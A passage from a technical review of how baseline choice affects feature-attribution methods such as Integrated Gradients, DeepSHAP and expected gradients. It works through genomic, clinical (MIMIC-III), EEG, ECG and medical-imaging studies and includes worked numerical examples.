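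Using too few steps doesn't seem to be the reason, since 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results. Similarly, Phuycharoen and colleagues found HOXA2 sites nearly as well with 16 steps as with 512, although they needed as many as 512 to bring the sum reliably within 5% of the correct total.

A more likely cause is the path, which runs through inputs where a position can be part one base and part another. Prakash and colleagues plotted the logits along the path for one cell type. The logits didn't move smoothly from their values on the shuffled sequences to their values on the real ones, and sometimes moved further away first. DeepLIFT doesn't have this problem because it runs the network only on the two endpoints, which are both ordinary DNA sequences. This probably explains at least part of its advantage, although the benchmark didn't test this directly.

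For a convolutional network whose layers all have suitable rules, DeepSHAP with shuffled baselines is a better first choice than Integrated Gradients. An analyst who has to use Integrated Gradients should compare its ranking with that of gradient times input.

Another option is to change the path, which Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) tried in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* for models of splicing. In splicing, a cell cuts pieces out of an RNA copy of a gene and joins up the remaining pieces, called exons. Some exons are kept in one tissue but skipped in another, and the model predicts how often a cell keeps a given exon. Its input is a list of 1,357 measurements, including the strength of the signals for cutting and the presence of known motifs, rather than one-hot DNA.

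All zeros makes little sense here. One of the features is the exon's length, and an exon of length zero doesn't exist. Jha and colleagues also argue that biologists usually want to know what separates two groups of exons, which a blank input can't tell them. To study exons that the hippocampus, a part of the brain, treats differently from other tissues, they used exons that every tissue keeps as baselines. They considered several ways to choose from this group:

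| Baseline | How to choose it |
|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle value of each feature across the group |
| Cluster centers | Divide the group into clusters and use the center of each |
| Close | Pick group members that are similar to the input |
| Random | Pick group members at random |

They combined these baselines with paths that stay closer to real data. One path jumps between neighboring examples in the dataset. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it. This path runs in a straight line from the compressed baseline to the compressed input, and the autoencoder turns each point along it back into a full set of features.

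Prakash and colleagues cite this work as evidence that straight paths do poorly on splicing models, and suggest trying curved paths on models of protein binding. This is difficult with one-hot DNA because a path between two real sequences must either jump from one sequence to the next or pass through mixtures of bases that don't exist in DNA.

The method did produce a useful lead, that the protein A1CF regulates splicing in the liver. Jha and colleagues found support for this in data from mice without the A1CF gene and in measurements of where the protein binds. But the lead came from the whole procedure, including a statistical test for choosing features, so we can't credit it to the baseline alone.

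### Noise from one-hot encoding

All zeros has another disadvantage that is specific to one-hot data. The four numbers at each position of a real sequence always add up to 1, so training never shows the network what to do when they add up to anything else. Take two models that read a single base:

Model 1: 0.5A + 0.2C − 0.1G + 0.2T

Model 2: the same, plus 3 × (A + C + G + T − 1)

For any real base, the part in brackets is zero and the models give the same output. Training data can't tell them apart. If the input is A, however, their attributions can differ:

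| Baseline | Score in Model 1 | Score in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Equal mixture | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These scores add up the contributions of all four numbers at the position. The extra 3 cancels whenever the baseline's four numbers also add up to 1, as they do for a shuffle, an equal mixture or a set of base frequencies. It doesn't cancel for an all-zeros baseline, and in a real network the extra amount can vary from one position to the next, which adds noise to the scores.

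Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, measured how often gradients point well outside the space of real DNA. They split the gradient at each position into one part for changes from one base to another and a second part for changes in the sum of the four numbers that encode the base. When the angle between the gradient and the space of real DNA is 30°, the second part is half as long as the whole gradient. In each attribution map, the angle exceeded 30° at about 20–40% of positions and 60° at about 5–15%.

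Their correction subtracts the average of the four gradients from each one. In the example, the four gradients in Model 2 are 3.5, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.2, which average 3.2. The corrected score for A is therefore 0.3, the same as in Model 1. Using an equal mixture of the four bases as the baseline also gives 0.3, because subtracting the average gradient is equivalent to comparing A with that mixture.

On simulated sequences with known motifs, the correction consistently improved the match between the scores and the motifs for four methods, including Integrated Gradients and expected gradients. Majdandzic and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients from all zeros, so this baseline was still in use for DNA after the 2021 benchmark. Their expected gradients used 10 shuffles of each input, so by the argument above the noise should already have cancelled. It probably hadn't because they seem to have multiplied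 the averaged gradients by the input instead of by the difference between the input and the baseline.

An analyst who uses shuffles and adds up all four contributions at each position therefore doesn't need the correction for the final scores. With an all-zeros baseline, the correction is an improvement that takes one line of code. But neither approach fixes the erratic logits that Prakash and colleagues found between sequences. That is a separate problem, because the four numbers at a position that is half A and half G still add up to 1.

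### How many shuffles to use

Each extra shuffle adds to the computing cost, so it helps to know what it buys. Suppose replacing a certain base with any other lowers the output by 1, and all four bases are equally common. About a quarter of the shuffles will have the same base at that position by chance and give it a score of 0. The rest will give it a score of 1, so the average over many shuffles is 0.75. With fewer shuffles, the average varies by luck:

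| Number of shuffles | Expected score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Increasing the number of shuffles from 1 to 20 removes most of the error. Going from 20 to 100 takes five times as much computation and reduces the error by only another 0.06, which fits the benchmark's finding that gains taper off after 20. The table is only a rough guide because real errors also depend on how the bases interact.

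Recent studies have used from 10 to 100 shuffles of each input. At the upper end, Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo*, ran DeepSHAP with 100 shuffles to explain models of open DNA in mouse embryos. They also averaged the scores over six trained networks for each tissue. This reduces the variation between networks, which can rely on slightly different features even when trained on the same data. Extra shuffles wouldn't reveal those differences.

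Twenty shuffles is a sensible default for finding strong motifs. More are useful when the conclusion depends on a small difference, such as which of two neighboring bases matters more. Adding shuffles will not reveal the effect of a feature that every shuffle keeps, such as the share of G and C.

### When shuffling breaks the input

Shuffling works well when the input is a single unbroken DNA sequence, but two studies from 2026 had to adapt it for more complicated inputs.

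In *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types*, Dixon-Luinenburg, Bajwa and colleagues (2026) built MethylSeqNet, a model that reads DNA together with its methylation. Methylation is a chemical mark found mostly on a C just before a G, and it is often associated with inactive DNA. They used Integrated Gradients and averaged the scores over 20 dinucleotide shuffles.

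A dinucleotide shuffle keeps the number of CG pairs but moves them, so the methylation data no longer lines up with the sites that can be methylated. The whole path between baseline and input then runs through combinations of DNA and methylation unlike those in the training data. When the researchers scored DNA and methylation together, the methylation scores were noisy, with spikes that were probably meaningless.

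They solved this by scoring the two separately:

| What to score | DNA in the baseline | Methylation in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Shuffled | Roughly unchanged, with values estimated for the new CG sites |
| Methylation | Unchanged | 95% at every site |

The baseline sets methylation at 95% to represent inactive DNA. A site that is already 95% methylated matches the baseline and scores zero, so the scores mainly show where a lack of methylation affects the prediction. They can't show how much a heavily methylated site reduces activity.

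Separate baselines also produce separate totals. If a gene is active only when a motif is present and its site is unmethylated, the attributions in each map add up to the full drop in output, so an analyst shouldn't read the two maps as shares of the same prediction.

Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues describe the new maps as clean and easy to interpret, but they judged this by eye. The main argument for their approach is that methylation and CG sites should be kept together, which seems sound.

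Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026) describe a model of gene activity in oilseed rape and thale cress, a small plant common in research, in *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*. The model predicts how active a gene is from the DNA around the gene's start and end. They masked the parts that code for protein to stop the model from recognizing families of related genes. Shuffling a whole sequence would have scattered the masked positions among the real bases, producing a kind of input the model had never seen.

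They therefore cut each sequence into masked and unmasked stretches, shuffled only the unmasked ones, and rejoined all the stretches in their original order. They made 10 baselines this way for each gene and computed expected gradients. The masked stretches were identical in the input and the baselines, so they scored zero. A very short unmasked stretch, such as GATAAG, may have few possible shuffles, so its bases would often match the baseline and score too low.

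The same study shows why it can help to test a region directly. Average scores were highest in the untranslated regions at either end of the gene, which cells copy into RNA but don't turn into protein. Yet when Rockenbach and colleagues replaced the DNA upstream of the gene's start with random sequence, the share of variation in gene activity the model explained fell from about 55% to 11%. Randomizing the DNA just after the start lowered it only to 36%.

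These results are compatible. The upstream region was 5,000 bases long and the region after the start was 1,200, so modest scores per base can still add up to a large effect. Rockenbach and colleagues also suggest that average scores favor features with a strong, consistent effect and may miss those that affect different genes differently.

Their baseline may add to this problem. They expected the model's output on random DNA to be close to the lowest possible gene activity. If so, the output can't fall far below its baseline value, which makes features that reduce activity hard to spot. An active gene will also tend to have larger scores than an inactive one, because there is a larger difference from the baseline output to divide among its features.

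### Baselines for genetic variants

Some DNA models take a person's variants at selected positions as input instead of a sequence. In *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict which of 24 populations a person comes from, using 229,986 positions where people's DNA commonly differs. The input at each position is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies the person has of the less standard version. The researchers then rescaled the inputs so that the average at each position was zero.

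Shuffling would be meaningless here, because a 2 at one position is unrelated to a 2 at another. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues compared three single baselines and four sets of 96. To test each option, they ranked the positions by their DeepLIFT scores and gradually scrambled each person's data, starting from either the highest or the lowest score. They summarized the model's accuracy during the scrambling as an area between 0 and 1. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring positions are scrambled first, giving a small area, and slowly when the lowest-scoring positions are scrambled first, giving a large one.

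The table shows the first test with values swapped at random between people, and the second with values copied from the most similar person in the training and validation data:

| Baseline | Highest scores first (lower is better) | Lowest scores first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all people | 0.039 | 0.840 |
| Standard human reference genome | 0.049 | 0.753 |
| Person whose prediction was least certain | 0.048 | 0.796 |
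| 96 real people | 0.040 | 0.839 |
| 96 artificial people, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely | 0.055 | 0.779 |
| 96 artificial people, based on overall frequencies | 0.040 | 0.839 |
| 96 artificial people, based on each population's frequencies | 0.040 | 0.839 |

Every baseline found influential positions, as each did better in the first test than scrambling positions in random order, which gave an area of 0.481. The baselines' areas in that test differ by at most 0.016, about twice the variation between training runs. The second test separates them more clearly, with gaps of up to 0.087. The reference genome did worst, and artificial people with unrealistic values did nearly as badly. The average did as well as any of the realistic sets with a fraction of the computation.

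The best single baseline was not neutral, because most of the trained models classified inputs close to the average as Puerto Rican. Using the person with the least certain prediction as the baseline was closer to the usual advice about neutral outputs, but gave worse scores. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues also found that each single baseline did best when the test replaced values with those from the same baseline, much as blurred baselines did well when the test blurred photographs, so they used more than one way of scrambling the data.

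The training method may explain why an average works here when expected base frequencies did poorly on DNA sequences. To help the model cope with missing data, the researchers hid 99.5% of the positions at random during training. They used dropout, a standard technique that replaces hidden values with zero, which is also the average after rescaling. The model was therefore trained on many inputs that were almost entirely average, whereas a network trained on one-hot DNA never receives a position that is 30% A and 20% C. The average may not work as well for a genetic model trained without this step.

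## Building baselines from data or from the model's own output

An analyst can remove the motifs from a DNA sequence by shuffling it, but shuffling a patient's record would swap values such as age and heart rate. Setting every value to zero would describe a newborn with no heartbeat, not a patient with missing data. Heart and brain recordings aren't much easier, since a flat line on a heart monitor signals an emergency rather than missing information. When no blank input exists, analysts can use real examples as baselines or look for inputs on which the model's output is neutral in some sense.

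### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over many random draws. Each draw picks a baseline x′ from D and a point α between 0 and 1 on the line from that baseline to the input. A draw needs one gradient, so 1,000 gradient evaluations can cover 1,000 baselines, compared with 20 for ordinary Integrated Gradients at 50 steps each. The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the average output over D. This equality is only approximate with a limited number of draws, and a large convergence delta suggests the analyst needs more draws.

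A single baseline gives zero attribution to any measurement on which it matches the input. Averaging the attributions over several hundred patients, each used as a baseline, fixes this because few of them match the input on any one measurement. It also keeps any single unusual patient from having much influence.

But averaging can also hide a feature. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first feature's score is (x₁ − 1)² for the input minus the same quantity for the baseline. This quantity averages 2 over the data, so an input with x₁ = 2.41 gets an average score of almost zero. With individual baselines, the feature's score is typically about 2.4 away from zero, but the positive and negative scores cancel in the average, as they did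 for the hour of the day in the bicycle-rental example.

When an analyst ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, it matters whether the scores are averaged across baselines before or after taking absolute values. If two baselines give a feature scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the absolute value of the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.5. Hentschel ranks features by the absolute value of the average. Reporting the average absolute value as well would reveal the cancellation. With too few draws, a feature whose exact score is zero gets a small positive or negative score by chance, and taking the absolute value makes that error look like importance.

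Hentschel treats all these methods as averages of Integrated Gradients over some distribution of baselines. A single baseline puts all the weight on one point, while expected gradients usually spreads it evenly over the training data. An analyst who averages over many baselines must still decide which patients to include, how many, and in what proportions. DeepSHAP's background set requires the same decisions.

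### How many patients to include

According to Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, the SHAP library's documentation suggests that 100 random training examples are enough background data. They tested this on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It covers 44,918 admissions, including 3,958 in which the patient died. A small network predicted death from 21 variables, such as age, blood pressure and blood lactate.

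The researchers drew 100 random background sets of each size, from 100 patients up to 1,000, and explained the same 13,476 admissions with DeepSHAP each time. The scores varied less with larger sets:

| Variable | Variance with 100 patients | With 500 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 325 | 49 | 23 |
| Age | 153 | 22 | 11 |
| Sodium | 60 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Heart rate | 27 | 8.9 | 5.2 |

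Each figure is the sum of the variances for all the admissions, so the useful comparison is along a row. If random sampling is the only cause, using ten times as many patients should cut the variance about tenfold. The actual reductions ranged from about 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by importance and split each ranking into quarters. They then compared every pair of rankings in two ways. One measure checks whether a quarter contains the same variables, and the other checks whether neighboring variables appear in the same order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

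| Quarter of the ranking | Same variables, 100 patients | Same variables, 1,000 patients | Same order, 100 patients | Same order, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Bottom | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |

With 100 patients, an analyst can be fairly confident about which variables rank near the top, but not about which ranks first. The exact order remains uncertain even with 1,000 patients. The middle of the ranking is the least stable, probably because variables of similar importance swap places easily.

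Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the background set. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a run with 100 patients, then using as many as time allows. They studied only one network and one database, so 1,000 isn't a general rule. It is safer to draw two or three separate background sets and check that the conclusion is the same with each.

### Whether to balance the background set

A larger background set makes the average more precise but doesn't change which population is being averaged. Only 8.8% of the MIMIC-III patients died, so a random background set consists mostly of survivors. Liu, Ning and colleagues compared such a set with one in which half the patients had died (*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, 2022).

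Blood urea nitrogen, age and oxygen saturation kept roughly the same ranks. Heart rate, lactate, platelet count and three measures of blood pressure moved up, while creatinine, chloride, temperature, hemoglobin and the anion gap moved down. The researchers had marked 14 odd points in a plot of the scores, such as a patient whose age score went against the general trend of risk rising with age. Balancing the background set removed 11 of them.

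Liu and colleagues see the odd points as noise caused by the imbalance. That may be right for some of them, but a smoother plot isn't necessarily more accurate, because a network can respond to age differently in patients with different illnesses. As a second test, they trained new models on only the top-ranked variables. Balancing both the background set and the patients to explain changed the ranking, and the AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) with the top three variables rose from 0.733 to 0.747. That was the largest gain, and there was none once the models used 12 or more variables. This test shows which variables predict death across many patients, but not whether one patient's scores are right.

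Balancing also changes the comparison. Suppose a model's average output is 0.2 for survivors and 0.7 for patients who died, and we want to explain a patient with an output of 0.3:

| Share of deaths in the background set | Average output on the baselines | Sum of the patient's attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 0.244 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The same patient's risk is slightly raised in the first row and much reduced in the second. A doctor who wants to know why this patient is at higher risk than a typical one should keep the original proportions. A balanced set compares the patient with a mix of patients not found on any ward, although it may help a researcher who wants to rank the variables that separate deaths from survivals. A background set of survivors only is the natural choice for explaining why this patient is less safe than the survivors.

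### Brain recordings

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explained networks that detect depression from two-second electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken through 19 electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 140 adults, half of them with major depressive disorder, and the networks classified 91% of them correctly on average.

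The researchers describe two baselines for Integrated Gradients. One is all zeros, which they treat as an absence of signal, and the other is random noise with the same average and variance as the training data, which keeps the signal's typical size but not its rhythms. Neither looks much like a brain recording. If the noise has an independent value at each time point, it also contains frequencies above 40 Hz, which the researchers had filtered out of every recording.

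They report that the ranking of electrodes stayed similar when they changed the baseline. It is unclear which baselines they compared, because they name zeros and Gaussian noise in the methods section but zeros and baselines specific to each person in the results section. They also ranked electrodes by the average size of their scores across time, recordings and people. A preliminary analysis of which moments mattered gave unstable results, so the similar electrode rankings don't mean that a map of one person's two-second recording would stay similar with a different baseline.

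The same study compared rankings from different methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. DeepSHAP agreed only weakly with the other methods, at 0.36 to 0.44, whereas Integrated Gradients reached 0.89 with a method that shuffles one electrode's signal at a time. Šarčević and Frid attribute the difference to the assumptions behind each method. But DeepSHAP also used different baselines, 40 random training recordings for each network, which is fewer than the 100 patients that left the exact order unsettled in MIMIC-III. Separating the two explanations would require running Integrated Gradients with those same 40 recordings.

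### Heart recordings

Heart recordings have a more natural baseline, because cardiologists compare an electrocardiogram (ECG) with a normal or resting one. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) uses an ECG recorded while sitting as the baseline. Its network recognizes seven activities, from sitting to running, using the ECGs of 54 people.

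Two recordings rarely start at the same point in a heartbeat, which creates differences that have nothing to do with the activity. Take a heartbeat of five time points with a single spike:

| Recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resting baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input minus baseline | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input minus baseline, after shifting the baseline by one point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

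The heartbeats are identical, but without the shift two time points could get large scores. Getnet and colleagues align the recordings as follows:

1. Estimate the length of one heartbeat in the resting ECG.
2. Shift the resting ECG by every possible amount up to one heartbeat.
3. For each shift, multiply the two recordings point by point and add up the products.
4. Use the shift with the largest total as the baseline.

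This can align the starts of the recordings, but it doesn't correct for differences in heart rate. If a resting person's heart beats once a second and a runner's beats every 0.4 seconds, aligning the first spikes leaves the second ones 0.6 seconds apart. The analyst could stretch each heartbeat to a common length, but that would hide any effect of heart rate.

The highest scores fell around the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the tall spike in each heartbeat, while the spike scored low. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes the spike least. The alignment may also partly explain the spike's low score. The spikes contribute most to the total in step 3, so the best shift tends to line them up, and features that match the baseline get scores close to zero. The study gives no numerical comparison with a zero baseline, so the main argument for a resting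 ECG is its medical meaning. That is still a good reason to prefer it, since doctors already ask what differs from a person's resting heartbeat.

### Uncertain, average or healthy

The other approach starts from the model's output and works back to an input. The analyst first decides which output counts as neutral, and researchers have proposed at least three answers. An invented model shows how much they differ. It predicts the risk of death as

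0.05 × lactate + 0.004 × (age − 40)

The patient is 65 and has a lactate level of 4, so the predicted risk is 0.30.

| Baseline | Lactate | Age | Output on the baseline | Score for lactate | Score for age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient the model is unsure about | 6 | 90 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| An average patient | 2 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| A healthy version of the same patient | 1 | 65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

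The first row explains why the risk is 30% rather than 50%, so both features count in the patient's favor. The second explains why the risk is above average. In the third, age scores zero because recovery wouldn't change the patient's age. The rows answer different questions, and a doctor can't use a test of which baseline is most accurate to choose between them.

### Maximum-entropy baselines

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines a neutral input as one that leaves the model as uncertain as possible. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

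H = −Σ p × log p, summed over the classes

With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum of 0.69. To find the baseline, the analyst starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the entropy. The analyst needs to do this only once per model, because the same baseline works for every input.

Tan first tested the idea on small synthetic tables in which only some features determined the label, so the correct attributions were known. Tan tried every baseline that gives all features the same value. The one with the highest entropy was close to the one that gave the most accurate attributions.

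The right attributions for handwritten digits are unknown, so a combined vote of several attribution methods was used in their place. For two networks, the baseline that best matched the vote was almost the same as the one with the highest entropy. For two others, it shifted toward the highest-entropy baseline but matched it less closely. Entropy peaked near a baseline of zero for the first two networks and further from zero for the others, which may explain why a zero baseline works for some models. However, the vote measures only agreement between the methods, which can share the same mistake.

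Many inputs can leave a model equally uncertain. In the invented model above, a 40-year-old with a lactate level of 10 also has a predicted risk of 0.50. With that baseline, lactate scores −0.30 and age scores 0.10, so age now adds to the patient's predicted risk. Both baselines have the same entropy, so entropy can't be used to choose between them. The definition also doesn't require the baseline to be realistic, so the search could end at something like the doctored microscope picture.

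A patient with strong signs of both recovery and decline could also get a prediction of 50%, so an uncertain prediction doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of evidence. And where only 8.8% of patients die, a 50% risk is alarming, even though it counts as neutral under the formula.

### Neutral-prediction baselines

Hentschel instead defines neutral as the best prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. For house prices, this is the average price. For a classifier, it is how common each class is, so a mortality model would start from about 8.8%. Many different inputs usually give that output, and the method averages over real examples near it:

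CIG(x) = E[IG from x′ to x, given that F(x′) is neutral]

The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the training data and record how far each output is from the neutral one.
2. Give the examples with the smallest gaps the most weight. The weight is exp(−½(gap/τ)²), where τ is small enough that only about 5% of the examples have gaps below it.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that the weighted average output is exactly neutral.
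4. Compute Integrated Gradients from each example and average the attributions using these weights.

If τ is 0.02, an example with a gap of 0.02 gets 61% of the weight of one with no gap, and an example with a gap of 0.04 gets 14%.

For the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ used earlier, the average output is 2, but the output on the average input (0, 0) is only 1. The input (3, 0) has an output of 4:

| Baselines | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
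|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All the data, as in expected gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Data with neutral outputs | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

The last two rows divide the same total differently. Examples with neutral outputs have an average x₂ of 0.44, so an ordinary x₂ of 0 counts as slightly low by comparison. Hentschel describes the gap between the two rows as a bias in expected gradients. The gap is a bias only if the goal is to compare against neutral outputs, and Hentschel also says that other questions need other baselines.

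On real data, the method changed overall rankings very little but often changed individual explanations. Hentschel compared it with expected gradients on small images of digits and on house sales in Ames, Iowa:

| | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between overall importance scores | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Cases in which both methods chose the same top feature | About 55% | Roughly 80% |

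A study that publishes only an overall ranking could therefore report that the baseline hardly matters, even though the explanation for a single house or patient depends on it. The neutral baselines were also faster, taking 1.5 seconds to explain 1,000 house prices with 123 baselines, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients with 1,000 baselines.

None of these comparisons shows that the neutral attributions are more accurate, and the analyst still has to choose the neutral value. That choice can be hard for a mortality model. Liu and colleagues weighted deaths by 0.92 and survivals by 0.08 when training theirs, which would push its average output well above the real death rate, and either value could then serve as the neutral point. Examples near the chosen output may also be rare. The digit classifier was right 98.1% of the time, so it was probably confident about most images.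 A weighted set of images can have a neutral average output even if few of the images have neutral outputs.

### Healthy versions of the same patient

The third approach is the one behind the ideal medical baseline described earlier, the same patient's scan without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* generates an approximation with a variational autoencoder, a version of the compressing network described earlier for splicing models:

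1. Compress the patient's image.
2. Adjust the compressed numbers step by step until the classifier labels the rebuilt image as healthy with enough confidence.
3. Use that rebuilt image as the baseline.
4. Optionally, vary the numbers slightly to make 50 healthy versions and average the attributions.

The paper tested this on pressure recordings from the esophagus during swallowing, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and brain scans with tumors. It measured how well the scores picked out the area marked as diseased, again as an AUC:

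| Baseline | Esophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One healthy version | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 healthy versions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The healthy versions helped most with the esophagus recordings, where disease often appears as missing pressure. A zero baseline is a poor choice there because it looks like the disease. The share of attribution outside the marked area also fell, from 85% with a zero baseline to 73% with one healthy version.

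For the other two conditions, a plain image did about as well. Air around a collapsed lung looks dark, and the best baseline for the X-rays was white (all ones). Most of the tumors looked bright, and black was nearly the best baseline for them. A plain baseline may be enough when the disease has a consistent brightness and the analyst picks the opposite extreme. The paper also reports that the autoencoder sometimes produced unrealistic chest X-rays, which would explain its weaker results there.

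A generated image counts as healthy when the classifier labels it healthy, so it may differ from the scan in any feature that changes the label, whether or not a doctor would call that feature disease. Autoencoders also tend to lose fine detail, and detail missing from the baseline can receive attribution. One can check for this by using an unedited reconstruction of the scan as a second baseline. Any highlights in the resulting map come from the reconstruction, not the disease.

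### Changing the sampling or the path

Some methods aim to make the result depend less on the baseline without looking for a better one. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, start with an ordinary baseline, treat points on the line from it to the input as further baselines, and average the attributions. They prove that this is the same as weighting the gradients along a single path. If the points are spread evenly, the formula becomes

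PS-IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The only change from Integrated Gradients is the extra factor α, which gives little weight to gradients near the starting baseline. The method therefore needs no more computation. The attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output along the path.

The extra weight can bring back the problem that Integrated Gradients was meant to solve. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes only in the first half of the path. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1, but the weighted version gives it only 0.25.

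Kamalov and colleagues also prove that random noise in the gradients causes a third as much variance in the weighted scores as in ordinary Integrated Gradients scores, and they confirmed this by adding noise to three small functions. But the weighting also shrinks the scores. In a linear model it halves every score. Halving the ordinary scores would cut their variance to a quarter, so in that case the weighted scores are noisier relative to their size. The analyst still has to choose the starting baseline and how to spread the points along the line. A feature that equals its value in the starting baseline still scores zero.

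*FRInGe* removes the need to pick a baseline input. It starts at the real image and changes it in small steps so that the predicted probabilities move towards equal values for every class, the same target as in Tan's method. The probabilities follow the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao distance. To find this route, the method takes the square root of each probability, which places every set of probabilities on a sphere, and follows the arc between the starting and target points. The halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), for example, is about (0.72, 0.28). The method adds up the gradients of the logit as the image changes.

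The final image in this process is the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the logits for the original image and for the baseline, even if the final probabilities are far from equal. Limiting the size of each step usually made the sum more accurate but left the probabilities further from the target.

*FRInGe* beat ten other methods on five of six image classifiers in a test of whether the sizes of the attribution scores match changes in the model's confidence. It did less well on simpler tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores. On the ResNet-18 classifier, it scored 0.130 for removing pixels, while a method based on blurring scored 0.096 (lower is better). Those tests also blurred the pixels, which may have favored the blurring method. When the researchers changed the input images slightly, *FRInGe*'s attributions were more stable than those of Integrated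 Gradients on two classifiers and less stable on four.

The analyst still has to choose the target probabilities. These can, for example, be equal for all classes or tied between two, which would suit a doctor deciding between two diagnoses. The analyst also sets the step limit and a penalty on abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, and the results were most sensitive to these two settings. A heart recording would need a different penalty, because each heartbeat naturally contains a tall, abrupt spike.

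## Testing how far a result depends on the baseline, and reporting it

A single attribution map can't show which of its highlights would survive a change of baseline. Finding out takes a few extra runs:

1. Write down the question as "Why this output instead of that one?"
2. Choose two or three baselines that fit the question, before looking at any maps.
3. Record the model's output on each baseline and the convergence delta for each map.
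4. Compare the maps with a rank correlation and a count of shared top features.
5. If a baseline involves random draws, draw again and see how much the map changes.
6. Edit the input to check the main highlights.

The baselines in step 2 should be different ways of representing the same thing, such as masks and zero embeddings for hidden words, rather than baselines that set up different comparisons, such as all loan applicants and accepted applicants.

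In step 3, each baseline should get as many steps or samples as it needs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 samples for every baseline, but notes that constant images tend to need fewer than random ones. If all baselines get the same number, a random one can look worse just because its scores haven't converged. If more steps don't shrink the delta, the cause may be a software error, which the analyst should fix before comparing baselines.

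### An invented example with six tokens

Suppose a sentiment model labels "the film was not very good" as negative. Its output, the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive", is 3.0. The output is 0.2 when masks replace all the words and 1.0 when zero embeddings do. All the numbers in this example are made up:

| Token | Score with masks | Rank | Score with zeros | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
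|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 6 | 0.60 | 2 | 16 |
| film | 0.20 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| was | 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
| not | 1.70 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| very | 0.45 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| good | 0.30 | 3 | −0.20 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum | 2.80 | | 2.00 | | 26 |

Both sums match the differences in output, so both maps pass the sum check. But an output of 1.0 on the zero baseline means the model gives "negative" a probability of 73% there, which is a reason to doubt that this baseline represents a blank text.

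With n tokens and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

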